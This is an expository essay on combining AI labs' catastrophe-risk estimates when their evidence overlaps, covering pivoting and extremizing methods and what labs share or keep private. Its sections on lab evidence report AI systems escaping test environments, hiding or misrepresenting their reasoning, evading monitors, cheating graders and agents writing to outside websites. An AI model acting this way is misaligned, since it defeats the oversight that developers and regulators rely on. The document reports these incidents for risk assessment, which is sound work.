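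A regulator could gain more from pooling if it knew that some of the evidence was private. *Optimality of Split Covariance Intersection Fusion* (2023) divides each sensor's error into a part with unknown correlations and a part known to be independent. A regulator could similarly average the estimates that might rest on shared evidence, then add the full effect of each lab's proven private evidence. Suppose three labs each show that an undisclosed test of their own raised their estimate from 6% to 8%, and that the three results are independent given the outcome. The pooled estimate is then 14%, even if the regulator has no idea how much of the evidence behind the 6% is shared. Methods for such cases are less settled, and *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion* (Ajgl and Straka, 2024) describes partial knowledge of correlations as an active area of research.

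## Separating shared from private evidence by asking

A regulator who doesn't know how much evidence the labs share can ask them questions that might reveal it. *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* (Palley and Soll, 2019) proposes asking each forecaster for both an estimate and a peer prediction, which is a guess at the average of the other forecasters' estimates. Comparing the average estimate with the average peer prediction can show which way the shared evidence is pulling the estimates, even to someone who has seen none of that evidence.

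### Why the gap reveals the pull of shared evidence

Suppose the evidence that three labs share supports a risk of 5%, and each lab also has private evidence that would support 11% on its own. A lab that gives the two equal weight reports 8%.

To predict its rivals' reports, the lab has to guess what their private evidence shows. Its best guess is its own estimate of the risk, 8%. It knows the rivals will give half the weight to the shared evidence, so it expects them to report 6.5%, halfway between 5% and 8%. That is closer to the shared evidence than the lab's own estimate, because the lab has no reason to think the rivals' private evidence is as alarming as its own.

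Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, gives the general derivation. Let s be the shared-evidence estimate as a plain probability, w the weight each lab gives its private evidence, and tᵢ the probability that lab i's private evidence would support on its own. If every lab has private evidence, lab i's estimate fᵢ and peer prediction gᵢ are

fᵢ = (1−w)s + w tᵢ

gᵢ = (1−w)s + w fᵢ.

Let f and g be the averages of the estimates and the peer predictions. These are averages of probabilities, not of log-odds. Averaging the second equation and subtracting it from f gives

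f − g = (1−w)(f − s).

If f is above g, private evidence has raised the labs' estimates on balance, and if f is below g, it has lowered them. Palley and Soll's pivoting method adds a multiple of f − g to the average estimate. This extremizes the estimate by moving it away from s, and the regulator can do it without knowing s.

### How far to pivot

In a large crowd, the ideal pooled estimate is

f + (f − g)/(pw),

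where p is the proportion of forecasters who have any private evidence and w is the weight they give it. With p = 1 and w = 0.5, the gap of 1.5 percentage points counts twice, which takes the estimate from 8% to 11%. That is what the private evidence supports on its own, and in a large crowd the many private findings together would swamp the shared evidence.

A regulator is unlikely to know p or w, and underestimating either makes the correction too large. Palley and Soll therefore suggest the minimal pivot, 2f − g, which adds the gap once and is the smallest correction the formula allows, since neither p nor w can exceed 1. Rilling proposes the neutral pivot, 3f − 2g, which adds the gap twice. In the example, the minimal pivot gives 9.5% and the neutral pivot gives 11%.

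Rilling proves that, in a large crowd, the neutral pivot is the largest fixed correction whose expected squared error never exceeds the simple average's, whatever p and w are. If all values of p and w between 0 and 1 are equally likely, then 94% of the time the neutral pivot is closer to the ideal than the minimal pivot is, but 85% of the time it is still too small.

Under the same model, the correction should be smaller when there are only a few forecasters, such as three labs. If n labs all have private evidence and give it weight w, the right multiple of the gap is (n−1)/(1 + (n−1)w). The minimal pivot always multiplies the gap by 1, and the neutral pivot by 2.

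| Number of labs | Right multiple if w = 0.25 | If w = 0.5 | If w = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.33 | 1 |
| Very many | 4 | 2 | 1.33 |

With three labs, the neutral pivot always moves the estimate too far, and it does worse than the simple average if w is above 0.5. The minimal pivot never does worse than the average in this model, even with two labs. For the three labs at 8%, it gives exactly the right answer of 9.5%, which is the average of one part shared evidence at 5% and three equal parts private evidence at 11%.

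The shared-evidence formula gave 19% for three labs at 8% when the shared evidence supported 5%. Pivoting gives a different answer because it makes a different assumption about what the labs have learned. It treats the risk like the unknown bias of a coin, which each lab estimates from its own sample of flips. If every private sample points to 11%, combining them can't justify more than 11%. The shared-evidence formula treats each lab's finding as a separate clue to whether the catastrophe will happen, and several clues together can support a risk far above what any one of them supports. Pivoting therefore suits evidence about how often systems of a certain kind fail, while the formula suits independent signs that one particular system is dangerous.

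### Tests with coins, calories and basketball

Palley and Soll tested the method by asking people online to predict the number of heads in 100 flips of a biased coin. Everyone saw the same sample of flips, and some or all of them also saw extra flips. The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) that Rilling reports, in heads per 100 flips.

| Who saw extra flips | Simple average | Minimal pivot | Neutral pivot |
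|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, each seeing different flips | 7.5 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Some people, each seeing different flips | 12.8 | 10.7 | 9.4 |
| Some people, all seeing the same flips | 9.3 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The minimal pivot reduced the error by 29% when everyone had separate private flips, but by only 8%, which was not statistically significant, when the better-informed people had all seen the same extra flips. Even the best multiple of the gap, which Rilling chose in hindsight, would have left an error of 8.4. Fifty people who have watched the same flips have only one sample between them, so their estimates can all be wrong in the same direction, and no pivot can remove that error.

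Labs that use the same outside evaluator may be in a similar position. Suppose the shared evidence supports 5%, and two of three labs have also seen an evaluator's findings, which raise their estimates to 8%. The right pooled estimate is 8%. If those two labs each know that the other has seen the findings, each predicts that its rivals will average 6.5%, while the third lab predicts 5%. The average estimate is 7% and the average peer prediction is 6%, so the minimal pivot correctly gives 8%. But if neither lab knows that the other has seen the findings, each may expect both rivals to report 5%. The minimal pivot then gives 9% and the neutral pivot 11%, because both count the evaluator's findings as two discoveries.

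*Eliciting and Aggregating Forecasts When Information is Shared* (Palley, 2016) gives a separate pivot for each of three ways that information might be shared. To use them, a regulator would have to know which of the three ways applied.

Pivoting also helped with questions about everyday facts. The neutral pivot reduced the typical error by 9% for the calories in pictured meals, 13% for grocery prices, and 8% to 25% for true-or-false science statements, with the smallest gains on the two hardest of the five difficulty levels. College basketball was the only task in Rilling's comparison that required predicting the future, and the error there fell by 3% for one round of the tournament and by less than 1% for another. The labs' question is also about the future, so the basketball results may be the better guide to how much the labs would gain.

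### Knowledge weighting and surprising overshoot

Peer predictions can also help identify which forecasters to trust. *Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem* (Palley and Satopää, 2023) introduces knowledge weighting, which looks for weights that make the weighted average of the peer predictions match the actual average estimate, then applies those weights to the estimates themselves. The idea is that if a weighted crowd predicts other people's answers accurately, it has probably done a good job of separating shared from private information.

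Peker's surprising overshoot method counts how many peer predictions are above the average estimate. In Palley and Soll's model, a forecaster's peer prediction is above the average of a large crowd exactly when her own estimate is above the truth. So if 20% of peer predictions are above the average, about 20% of the estimates must be above the truth, and the method picks the estimate at the 80th percentile.

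When people had separate private flips, both methods did about as well as the pivots in Rilling's comparison. When the better-informed people had all seen the same flips, surprising overshoot did best, with an error of 8.1. But if three labs all report 8%, neither method can correct the estimate, because surprising overshoot picks one of the existing estimates and any weighted average of them is still 8%.

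In *Incentives for self-extremized expert judgments to alleviate the shared-information problem*, Peker (2022) suggests paying forecasters for the accuracy of the group's average instead of their own accuracy. Forecasters who expect the average to give shared evidence too much weight then have a reason to give their private evidence more weight. In the example of three labs, each would report 9.5% instead of 8%. In Peker's coin experiments, informed participants shifted on average towards their private flips. A regulator using this method would have to average the reports without extremizing them, since the labs would already have corrected for the shared evidence.

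### Methods for yes-or-no events

*Peer Expectation in Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Kong, 2024) uses peer predictions to estimate the starting point that the shared-evidence formula needs. The method assumes the forecasters' private evidence is independent given the outcome. A forecaster whose private evidence has not changed her estimate expects her peers to agree with her on average. We can therefore find the starting point if we can work out at which estimate a forecaster would predict that her peers' average equals her own.

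Suppose one lab reports 10% and predicts that its rival will report 6%, while the rival reports 20% and predicts 8%. If the labs have equally informative kinds of evidence, the peer prediction rises linearly with a lab's own estimate, by 2 points for every 10. A lab that reported 5% would therefore also predict 5%. That makes 5% the starting point, and combining the two reports from there gives 35%.

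The calculation is very sensitive to small errors in the peer predictions. If the first lab predicts 7% instead of 6%, the pooled estimate falls to 28%, and if it predicts 5%, the estimate rises to 49%. Rounding a peer prediction to the nearest whole number could shift the result by several points.

Kong also has a simpler rule, which starts from the average peer prediction and gives 27% in this example. Its worst-case regret is 0.0072, compared with at least 0.0225 for any rule without peer predictions. A refined version achieves 0.0026, which corresponds to a typical gap of 5 percentage points from the right answer, compared with at least 15 without peer predictions. The same guarantees hold if the two forecasters also share some evidence. The minimal pivot does much worse, with a regret of 0.0394, because it is designed for quantities like a coin's bias.

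Peer predictions help most when one lab has all of the other's evidence and more. The better-informed lab can then predict the other's report exactly, while the less-informed lab expects the other's report to equal its own on average. If one lab reports 20% and the other 5%, and both give a peer prediction of 5%, the lab at 20% must be the better informed, so the right pooled estimate is 20%.

In *Robust recalibration of aggregate probability forecasts using meta-beliefs*, Peker and Wilkening (2022) apply the straight-line idea to larger groups. They fit a line through everyone's estimates and peer predictions, find where the two would be equal, and extremize the average away from that point. They tested this on 910 true-or-false questions about science, state capitals, art prices and American football, with 79 to 98 people answering each. Extremizing from 50% would have moved the average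 in the wrong direction on 284 questions, compared with 207 when extremizing from the estimated point. Such errors fell from 263 to 40 on false statements but rose from 21 to 167 on true ones.

*Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd* (Martinie, Wilkening and Howe, 2020) compared peer predictions with ordinary extremizing on 500 science statements, using answers from 459 people. Extremizing the average by a factor of 2.5 improved its Brier score by only 0.004, while the minimal pivot improved it by 0.024. The paper's own method weights each forecast in proportion to the distance between the person's estimate and their peer prediction, so people without private evidence count for little. With extremizing added, this method's Brier score beat the simple average's by 0.066. These results suggest that asking one extra question can improve a pooled estimate much more than ordinary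 extremizing does, at least when about 90 people answer it.

### Whether the method would work for labs

The experiments in Rilling's comparison used 46 to 165 people per task. When Rilling drew smaller groups from the same data, the neutral pivot performed poorly with about five people, because the errors in so few reports didn't cancel out. *Robust Decision Aggregation with Second-order Information* (2023) finds that, in small groups whose members have different kinds of information, some regret is unavoidable even with peer predictions, and that sometimes the predictions don't help at all.

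Having many forecasters would not be enough if most of them relied on the same sources. Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai (2021), in *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs*, prove that estimates and peer predictions can reveal the true outcome in a large crowd. Their proof requires most people's information to be close to independent given the outcome, and they warn that it would not suit a crowd whose members all get their information from the same few noisy news sources.

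Pivoting can also produce negative probabilities when the estimates are low. If the labs' estimates average 1% and their peer predictions average 3%, the minimal pivot gives −1% and the neutral pivot gives −3%. Rilling replaces negative answers with 0%, which is tolerable for trivia, but reporting 0% to a regulator would mean saying that a catastrophe is impossible. Applying the minimal pivot in log-odds gives 0.33%, but the pivot's derivation does not cover log-odds. Palley and Soll also found that the minimal pivot helped most with coins whose true bias was close to 50%, and least with coins close to 0% or 100%. They suspect that some participants expected coins to be fair, which drew both their estimates and their peer predictions towards 50%.

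The method also depends on why the labs expect their rivals to disagree. Suppose all three labs have the same evidence and it supports 8%, but each thinks its rivals are complacent and will report 5%. The minimal pivot gives 11%, even though no lab has private evidence. In the coin experiments, people had little reason to think that others would misread the flips. Rival labs may well expect each other to misread the evidence, and a regulator can't tell from the numbers whether a lab expects its rivals to lack its evidence or to misread it.

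Peer predictions can't reveal complementary evidence either. The two labs with random digits would each report 10% and predict that the other would too, so the gap would be zero even though the digits together determine the answer. The regulator would need to know what the labs had found. *Tell Me Why* (2025) compares the value of such explanations from forecasters with the value of their beliefs alone.

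Labs that want approval for an irreversible step have a reason to misreport, and pivoting gives them more influence. With three labs and simple averaging, a lab that lowers its estimate by 3 points lowers the pooled estimate by 1 point. If the peer predictions stay the same, the minimal pivot doubles this effect to 2 points and the neutral pivot triples it to 3. A lab can also lower the pooled estimate by overstating its peer prediction. The regulator can check peer predictions against the rivals' actual reports and penalise inaccurate ones, but it has no similar check on the estimates of catastrophe.

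### Asking for an estimate from public evidence alone

A regulator could instead ask directly what the shared evidence supports. A commenter on Sevilla's post about extremizing proposed using two groups of forecasters, both trained to be calibrated: experts, and people who know little about the subject and would do only limited research. The second group's pooled estimate would be the point from which to extremize the experts' estimate.

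For the labs, a panel of independent AI researchers who had read the published papers and evaluations would probably come closer to the shared-evidence estimate than non-specialists would. The non-specialists' estimate would leave out technical research that every lab has read, so the regulator would count that research once for each lab. The researchers wouldn't have to ignore confidential findings because they would never have seen them, and the regulator could make the panel large enough for individual errors to cancel out.

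A panel of outsiders can still give the wrong starting point. The labs may share evidence that isn't public, such as an evaluator's confidential report they have all received. If public evidence supports 5% and the confidential report raises every lab's estimate to 8%, the shared-evidence formula gives 19% when the right answer is 8%. The panel may also interpret the same papers differently from the labs. If the labs have no private evidence and all report 5%, but the panel reads the evidence as supporting 3%, the formula counts the difference three times, as if each lab had separate private evidence, and gives 13%.

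Asking each lab for a second estimate based only on public evidence helps separate its private evidence from its general caution or optimism, which will probably affect both answers. But the lab then has to set aside what it knows privately. Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai argue that asking people what they believed before receiving their information is neither meaningful nor feasible once they have it, and cite experiments in which people struggled to reason about hypothetical situations. Psychologists call the difficulty of imagining not knowing something the "curse of knowledge". A researcher who has watched a system deceive its testers may find the published warnings more convincing than before.

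If labs only partly ignore their private evidence when estimating what the public evidence supports, the correction goes in the right direction but is too small. Suppose the public evidence supports 5%, three labs each report 8%, and their private evidence is independent. The formula gives 19% if the labs correctly put their public-evidence estimates at 5%, but only 14% if they put them at 6%. If they can't ignore their private evidence at all, they answer 8% to both questions and the pooled estimate stays at 8%. Peer predictions also give too small a correction if labs overestimate how much their rivals know about their private findings.

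Deliberate misreporting could be worse. If one of the three labs claims that the public evidence supports 10%, while the other two correctly say 5%, the pooled estimate falls from 19% to 13%, because the first lab's private evidence now seems reassuring. An independent panel would help because it would judge the same public evidence as the labs, and a lab whose answer was twice everyone else's would have to explain why.

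A lab could also ask staff who have not seen its confidential results for the public-evidence estimate, or record one estimate before a confidential evaluation and another afterwards. Neither approach requires anyone to forget what they have learned. The difference between the before and after estimates would show how much the evaluation changed the lab's view, but it would not capture private evidence the lab already had or show whether a rival had run the same test.

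## What AI labs know in common and what each knows alone

Whether two labs have the same evidence depends partly on what they publish, exchange and keep secret, but also on what each lab finds and uses. If three labs separately discover that a common training method teaches models to cheat, they all have the same piece of evidence even if none of them tells anyone, and a regulator would be wrong to count it three times. Conversely, a published paper that every lab can read is one lab's private evidence if only that lab takes it into account.

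### What the labs publish and exchange

Rivals can read a lab's published research in full as soon as regulators can. The same is true of system cards, the reports on a model's abilities and behaviour that labs publish when they release it. Some contain precise figures. According to Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, Anthropic reported in its system card for Opus 5.5 that the model tried to escape from a sealed test environment in 1.5% of runs in experiments where it couldn't complete its task without escaping. Rivals can use that figure, but Anthropic knows more about how the tests worked and so what the figure means.

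Public benchmarks also show labs how their rivals' models perform. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) notes that the leading Google, Anthropic and OpenAI models of early 2026 all scored around 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering. A year earlier, when scores were around 60%, outside researchers had predicted they would reach 87%. Anthropic's Mythos model then scored 93%, which Meserole considers only slightly above the trend. If outsiders can predict a lab's next score this well, the score gives the lab little private evidence.

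An outside evaluator and the lab it tests may know results that rival labs don't. OpenAI says in its entry for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that it works with the US and UK AI safety institutes and with METR and Apollo, two independent testing organisations. It includes their findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", so it may not publish all of them.

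Meserole says that many developers also have voluntary channels with the US government, including its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A lab's reports through these channels go to the government, not to its rivals. Unlike any of the labs, an institute that received confidential results from several of them could compare the results and tell a regulator whether two labs had found the same thing.

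OpenAI and Anthropic exchanged evidence more directly in the summer of 2025, when each ran its internal safety tests on the other's released models and published the results. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 alongside four of its own models. It found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in tests designed to catch false statements, and that they were worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting attempts to talk them out of their safeguards.

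OpenAI seems to have learned less about its own models. It had already found internally that its reasoning models did well, and it was generally already working on the weaknesses Anthropic identified. Some of Anthropic's tests covered less familiar areas, such as bizarre behaviour and whistleblowing. The overlap suggests that the two labs' private findings about a model are often nearly the same. However, two labs that test the same model should get similar results if their tests work. The exchange doesn't show whether they would find the same things in two different unreleased models.

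The exchange also covered only released models, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time the results came out. OpenAI says the tests looked for worrying behaviour that models might attempt, and did not estimate how likely that behaviour was in the real world. Each lab therefore learned how the other's older models behaved in the tests, but not how likely the other thought a catastrophe was.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Meserole runs, gives labs a private channel. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and they signed a voluntary sharing agreement in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists three categories of information that the agreement covers:

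- vulnerabilities and other weaknesses in models
- threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of prompts that defeat safeguards, and safety protocols. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security, including evaluations and internal safety policies. These terms seem broad enough to let a lab use the information when estimating risk.

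The agreement clearly covers a discovery that a model can help someone build a biological weapon, but it is less clear whether it covers a discovery that a model deceives its own developers. Deception could count as a weakness, or as evidence of "model autonomy", which the Forum lists as an example of a dangerous capability. But the Forum's examples of weaknesses are mostly ways for people to attack or misuse a model. A contributor to the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* points out that the full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't settle the question by reading it.

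Evidence shared through the Forum reaches only its members, although the Forum plans to try sharing with other AI companies. Suppose a regulator pools estimates from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which isn't a member. If a warning has circulated through the Forum, two of the three labs may have used it, and the shared-evidence formula would count it twice.

Labs send incident reports to authorities instead of to each other. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) identifies seven ways such systems can differ, including who submits and who receives reports. OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which gives a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning of it, and fifteen days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms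 the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, these reports go to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, not to the public.

An authority that receives incident reports from the labs may learn of an incident at one lab that the others don't know about. It can then treat the incident as private evidence without inferring this from anyone's estimates. If several labs report the same kind of incident, the authority will also know that their private findings are alike.

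The Frontier Model Forum argues that near misses belong in voluntary sharing channels, and warns that labs will share less if sharing can trigger a duty to report. Rivals and regulators may therefore not learn of a near miss unless the lab chooses to tell them.

| Source of evidence | What rivals learn | What only an evaluator or authority learns |
|---|---|---|
| Papers, system cards and risk reports | Everything in them | Nothing extra |
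| Public benchmarks | Scores of released models | Nothing extra |
| Outside evaluators and government institutes | Findings that the lab or evaluator publishes | Unpublished results |
| 2025 cross-evaluation | Published results for released models | Nothing extra |
| Frontier Model Forum | Weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities, for members only | Nothing, unless a lab reports it separately |
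| Incident reports under the EU code | Nothing, unless the lab also discloses the incident | Serious incidents |

### What each lab keeps to itself

A lab's private evidence can justify extremizing only if it bears on the question all the labs answered, it has affected the lab's estimate, and the other labs haven't also found it.

The most important private evidence probably comes from unreleased models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who say that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones and that these models have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Researchers also describe advanced internal models that hide their reasoning or give a misleading account of it.

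How much a lab's private findings matter depends on what the regulator asked. Suppose it asked about lab A's system, and lab B has private evidence that triples the odds that its own system is dangerous. If both systems started with a 5% risk, the risk for B's system is now about 14%. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance that the two systems are either both dangerous or both safe, and a 50% chance that their risks are unrelated. The risk for A's system then rises only to 9.3%. Lab B should report 9.3%, because reporting the 14% for its own system would overstate its evidence about A's.

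Each lab's tests are more relevant to a broader question, such as the risk from any system that can do AI research without human help. But rival labs' findings are also more likely to be nearly the same, because the tests then matter mainly for what they show about AI systems in general.

Evidence about an unreleased model may also fail to reach whoever produces the lab's estimate. Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. If researchers have watched a model evade its monitors but the official estimate doesn't reflect this, extremizing can't recover the missing evidence, because it only amplifies what is already in the reports.

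Knowledge of training faults can also be partly shared and partly private. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes a case in which an automated grader that scored an OpenAI model's work did not consistently flag unauthorised actions. It quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who sees reason to believe that OpenAI's training rewarded cheating that the scoring program missed. OpenAI can inspect its own graders but its rivals can't, so the details bear mainly on OpenAI's models. But other labs also train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and they may have found the same fault in their own graders. How badly the fault affected each lab's models, and whether the lab had fixed it, would remain private.

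OpenAI's published cases show how long an incident can stay out of rivals' estimates. By 16 October 2026 the company had disclosed 19 cases of misbehaving models, most of them from May or June. Forlini reports that the four newest cases happened in June, but OpenAI didn't know about three of them until August or September. Forlini dates the earliest of the 19 cases to January, while *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) mentions one from the previous October.

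Suppose the labs had given estimates in July, late September and November. An incident that happened in June, came to OpenAI's attention in early September and became public in October could not have affected any lab's July estimate. It could have affected only OpenAI's estimate in September, and every lab's by November. The regulator therefore needs the labs' estimates and the shared-evidence estimate to be from the same date.

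Disclosure may become faster. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, sets out a voluntary process for investigating and disclosing cases. Fried and Sabin report that OpenAI will publish cases ready for disclosure within six business days and those needing minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, usually involving other organisations, will take longer. These deadlines don't help with incidents the company hasn't noticed. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the industry has no common framework with explicit disclosure standards. A lab that discloses few incidents may have had few, or it may have looked less carefully or published less of what it found.

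Outsiders sometimes make an incident public before the lab does. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found about 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German software wiki. The day after they published their report, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. A regulator can't assume that an incident is private evidence just because the lab hasn't announced it.

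The number of undisclosed incidents also doesn't show how much private evidence a lab has. In September 2026, Mills reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, many of which were not yet public. Some came from tests in which the companies deliberately tried to make models misbehave. Suppose a lab has published that its model tried to escape in 150 of 10,000 test runs. If it then runs the same test another 10,000 times and sees another 150 attempts, it learns almost nothing that rivals can't infer from the published rate. It could learn much more from a single incident of an unfamiliar kind.

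The table gives rough answers for each kind of private evidence.

| Private evidence | Does it bear on a question about another lab's system? | Has it entered the lab's estimate? | Do rivals have near copies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour of unreleased models | Partly, if the systems are alike | Only if the researchers' findings reach whoever produces the estimate | Probably in outline, less so in detail |
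| Training details | Little, apart from faults in common methods | Perhaps indirectly | Probably, for common methods |
| Internal tests for known problems | Partly | Probably | Probably |
| Undisclosed incidents | Partly | Not before the lab discovers them | Probably, unless the incident is of a new kind |

### How different the labs' secrets are

There is a good case that the labs' evidence overlaps heavily. They use similar methods, face similar problems and have the same outside organisations test their models. According to Mills's September account, all the biggest labs were struggling to control persistent systems that look for ways around their guardrails, and the undisclosed incidents were comparable to those OpenAI had already published. If so, a lab that reads its rivals' disclosures and studies its own models may already know most of what its rivals are hiding.

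Labs also reveal private evidence through what they do and say. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until it was confident that it had better safeguards. Rivals could infer that it had seen something worrying, even without the test results. Anthropic's alignment lead, quoting an essay by Dario Amodei, wrote publicly that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. In November, Mills reported that both companies were struggling to control their unreleased models, which made the general problem public but not the details.

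The main reason to expect private evidence to grow is the gap between public and internal models. In June, Meserole argued that the latest capabilities followed trends that anyone could see. By November, according to Mills, breakthroughs at OpenAI and Anthropic had shocked researchers. If insiders were surprised, public trends no longer reliably showed what these labs had learned.

Some employees and outside researchers are also debating whether labs should stop releasing their most advanced models and use them only internally. That would cut off several sources of shared evidence. OpenAI tested the Claude models through a public interface, which an internal model wouldn't have. Independent researchers couldn't run benchmarks on it, and the lab might not publish a system card. Government institutes could still test it by agreement, so a regulator might learn much more about the labs than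 they know about each other.

More secrecy can raise or lower the overlap between labs' evidence, depending on whether they make the same discoveries. Suppose three labs each have ten equally important pieces of evidence, eight shared by all three and two private, so the overlap is 80%. If each lab then makes two further discoveries of its own, the overlap falls to 8/12, or 67%. If all three secretly make the same two discoveries, it rises to 10/12, or 83%. If the labs' original evidence covered half of the Gaussian model's pool and their reports still average 10%, the corrected estimate is 1.5% in the first case and 5.5% in the second.

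The labs' evidence may also be very unequal. When the question is about one lab's unreleased system, its developer has its own test results as well as the public evidence, while rivals have little besides the public evidence. Suppose the developer reports 12% and two rivals, relying only on public evidence, report 5%. If the developer is calibrated and has taken the public evidence into account, the right answer is 12%. Averaging the log-odds gives 6.7%, and extremizing by a factor of √3 lowers that to 1%. The developer has a lot of private evidence, but the rivals have none to combine with it.

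The labs' evidence probably overlaps heavily on questions about AI systems in general, because each lab's private findings tend to repeat what others have seen. For a question about one unreleased system, the developer may have a great deal of private evidence, but its rivals probably have little evidence that the developer lacks. Neither situation resembles a forecasting tournament in which many people have each found different useful facts.

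### Disagreement that outlasts discussion

One might expect labs with the same evidence to give the same estimate. On this view, a large disagreement is a sign that the labs have private evidence and that their average estimate needs extremizing.

The economists Lu Hong and Scott Page provide some support for this argument in *Interpreted and Generated Signals* (2009). They distinguish signals that come from a random process, such as readings from a noisy instrument, from signals that people form by interpreting a situation. People who attend to different features of the same situation can make different predictions without any random error.

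Suppose two labs have the same file on an AI system. One bases its risk estimate on how often the system has broken rules in tests, and the other on how much of the system's reasoning its developers can see. The system rarely breaks rules, but its developers usually can't see its reasoning, so the first lab estimates the risk at 3% and the second at 20%. Overlap counts only the evidence that forecasters use, so each lab has private evidence even though both had the whole file.

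If this is why the labs disagree, their estimates should converge once each has explained its reasoning, because the other can then take account of the feature it neglected. Robert Aumann proved a stronger result in 1976. Two people who start with the same probabilities and update them perfectly can't continue to disagree once their estimates are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on.

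The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which 22 participants who disagreed about the danger AI poses to humanity exchanged arguments and looked for the questions that divided them. The concerned group, made up of experts in the field, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. After a lot of discussion, neither group had moved much towards the other.

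They also looked for events before 2030 that would bring their estimates closer together. One of the best candidates was whether independent evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A lab might well learn the answer before anyone else, but the participants expected it to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

Most of the disagreement seems to have come from different expectations about the longer term and different views on how to judge such a risk. If so, neither group had many facts that the other lacked. Averaging the log-odds of 20% and 0.12% gives 1.7%, and extremizing by √3 gives 0.09%, which is lower than even the sceptics' estimate. That figure would be hard to justify when the concerned group still put the risk at about 20% after both groups had heard each other's reasons.

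The experiment doesn't show that disagreement between labs would have the same cause. It was small, and the researchers chose participants for their disagreement. The participants were also arguing about a risk over many decades, using mostly public information, whereas labs judging a particular system may have test results they can't discuss. And people can't always explain what they know. An experienced researcher may recognise a dangerous pattern in a model's behaviour but be unable to convince a sceptic, so some of the researcher's evidence remains private even after a long discussion.

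Insiders who share much of their evidence disagree too. Mills reports that some people at the labs think the problem of controlling advanced models is fixable, while others are unconvinced and say companies should stop training new models. These insiders may not all have seen the same tests, but they probably have much more evidence in common than rival labs do.

A regulator could find out why labs disagree by letting a small team from each lab read the others' evidence in confidence and then give a second estimate. Suppose two labs start at 3% and 20%. If both move to 25%, each had evidence the other lacked, and the combined evidence supports a higher risk than either lab first reported. If they stay at 3% and 20%, they probably disagree about how to interpret the evidence or about the base rate. Either way, there is little reason to extremize the second estimates, because the labs have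 already combined their evidence as far as they can.

Such an exchange would need legal protection. The Frontier Model Forum had to design its sharing arrangements to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, even though they cover only a narrow range of information. Labs might be more willing to let a government institute read all the files. The institute would learn whether the evidence differed, but not whether the labs could persuade each other.

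### The figures that exist

The figures published by labs and their leaders are hard to pool. Amodei's and Musk's personal estimates and the grades in Anthropic's *Risk Report* are not all about the same question. The 1.5% in Anthropic's system card is the frequency of one behaviour in tests designed to provoke it, and converting that into a probability of catastrophe would require many further assumptions.

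These sources don't measure overlap either. The Frontier Model Forum describes what kinds of information its members exchange, but not how much of each lab's evidence is shared this way or how much it has changed anyone's estimate. The 2025 cross-evaluation compared how models behaved, not what the labs believed about risk. Researchers have estimated overlap among superforecasters from their forecasts, but doing the same for the labs would require forecasts from them on many of the same questions.

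A government institute could measure the overlap more roughly by asking each lab for a confidential list of the findings that most affected its estimate and how much each one changed its log-odds. It could then match the lists to see how much of each lab's evidence the others also listed. If a lab's findings changed its log-odds by a total of 2 units, ignoring direction, and findings that a rival also listed account for 1.6 of those units, the overlap is roughly 80%. The institute would have to decide when two findings are the same, and the labs might forget some of what influenced them. But unlike a single figure for overlap, the lists would also show whether the private findings raised or lowered each estimate.

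## Choosing a factor when catastrophe forecasts cannot be scored

Forecasters usually choose an extremizing factor by testing several on old pooled estimates for questions with known outcomes. They keep the one that would have scored best, without working out how much their evidence overlaps. Neyman told Sevilla that the factor should come from data in this way, with theory only as a guide. For AI catastrophes there are no outcomes to test against, so a regulator has to use a factor fitted to other questions or choose one by weighing the consequences of getting it wrong.

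### How fitting works and why it fails here

Suppose the pooled estimate was 30% on each of ten past questions. If three of the ten events happened, the best factor is 1, because the estimates were right on average. If two happened, the best factor is 1.64, which turns 30% into 20%. If only one happened, it is 2.6. With so few questions, a single event can change the best factor from modest to very large.

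No AI catastrophe has happened, so every past estimate looks too high, and a larger extremizing factor always scores better. There is therefore no best factor, and fitting one to past forecasts would push all future estimates to 0%. But the record of weaker systems is poor evidence about systems far more capable than any in use.

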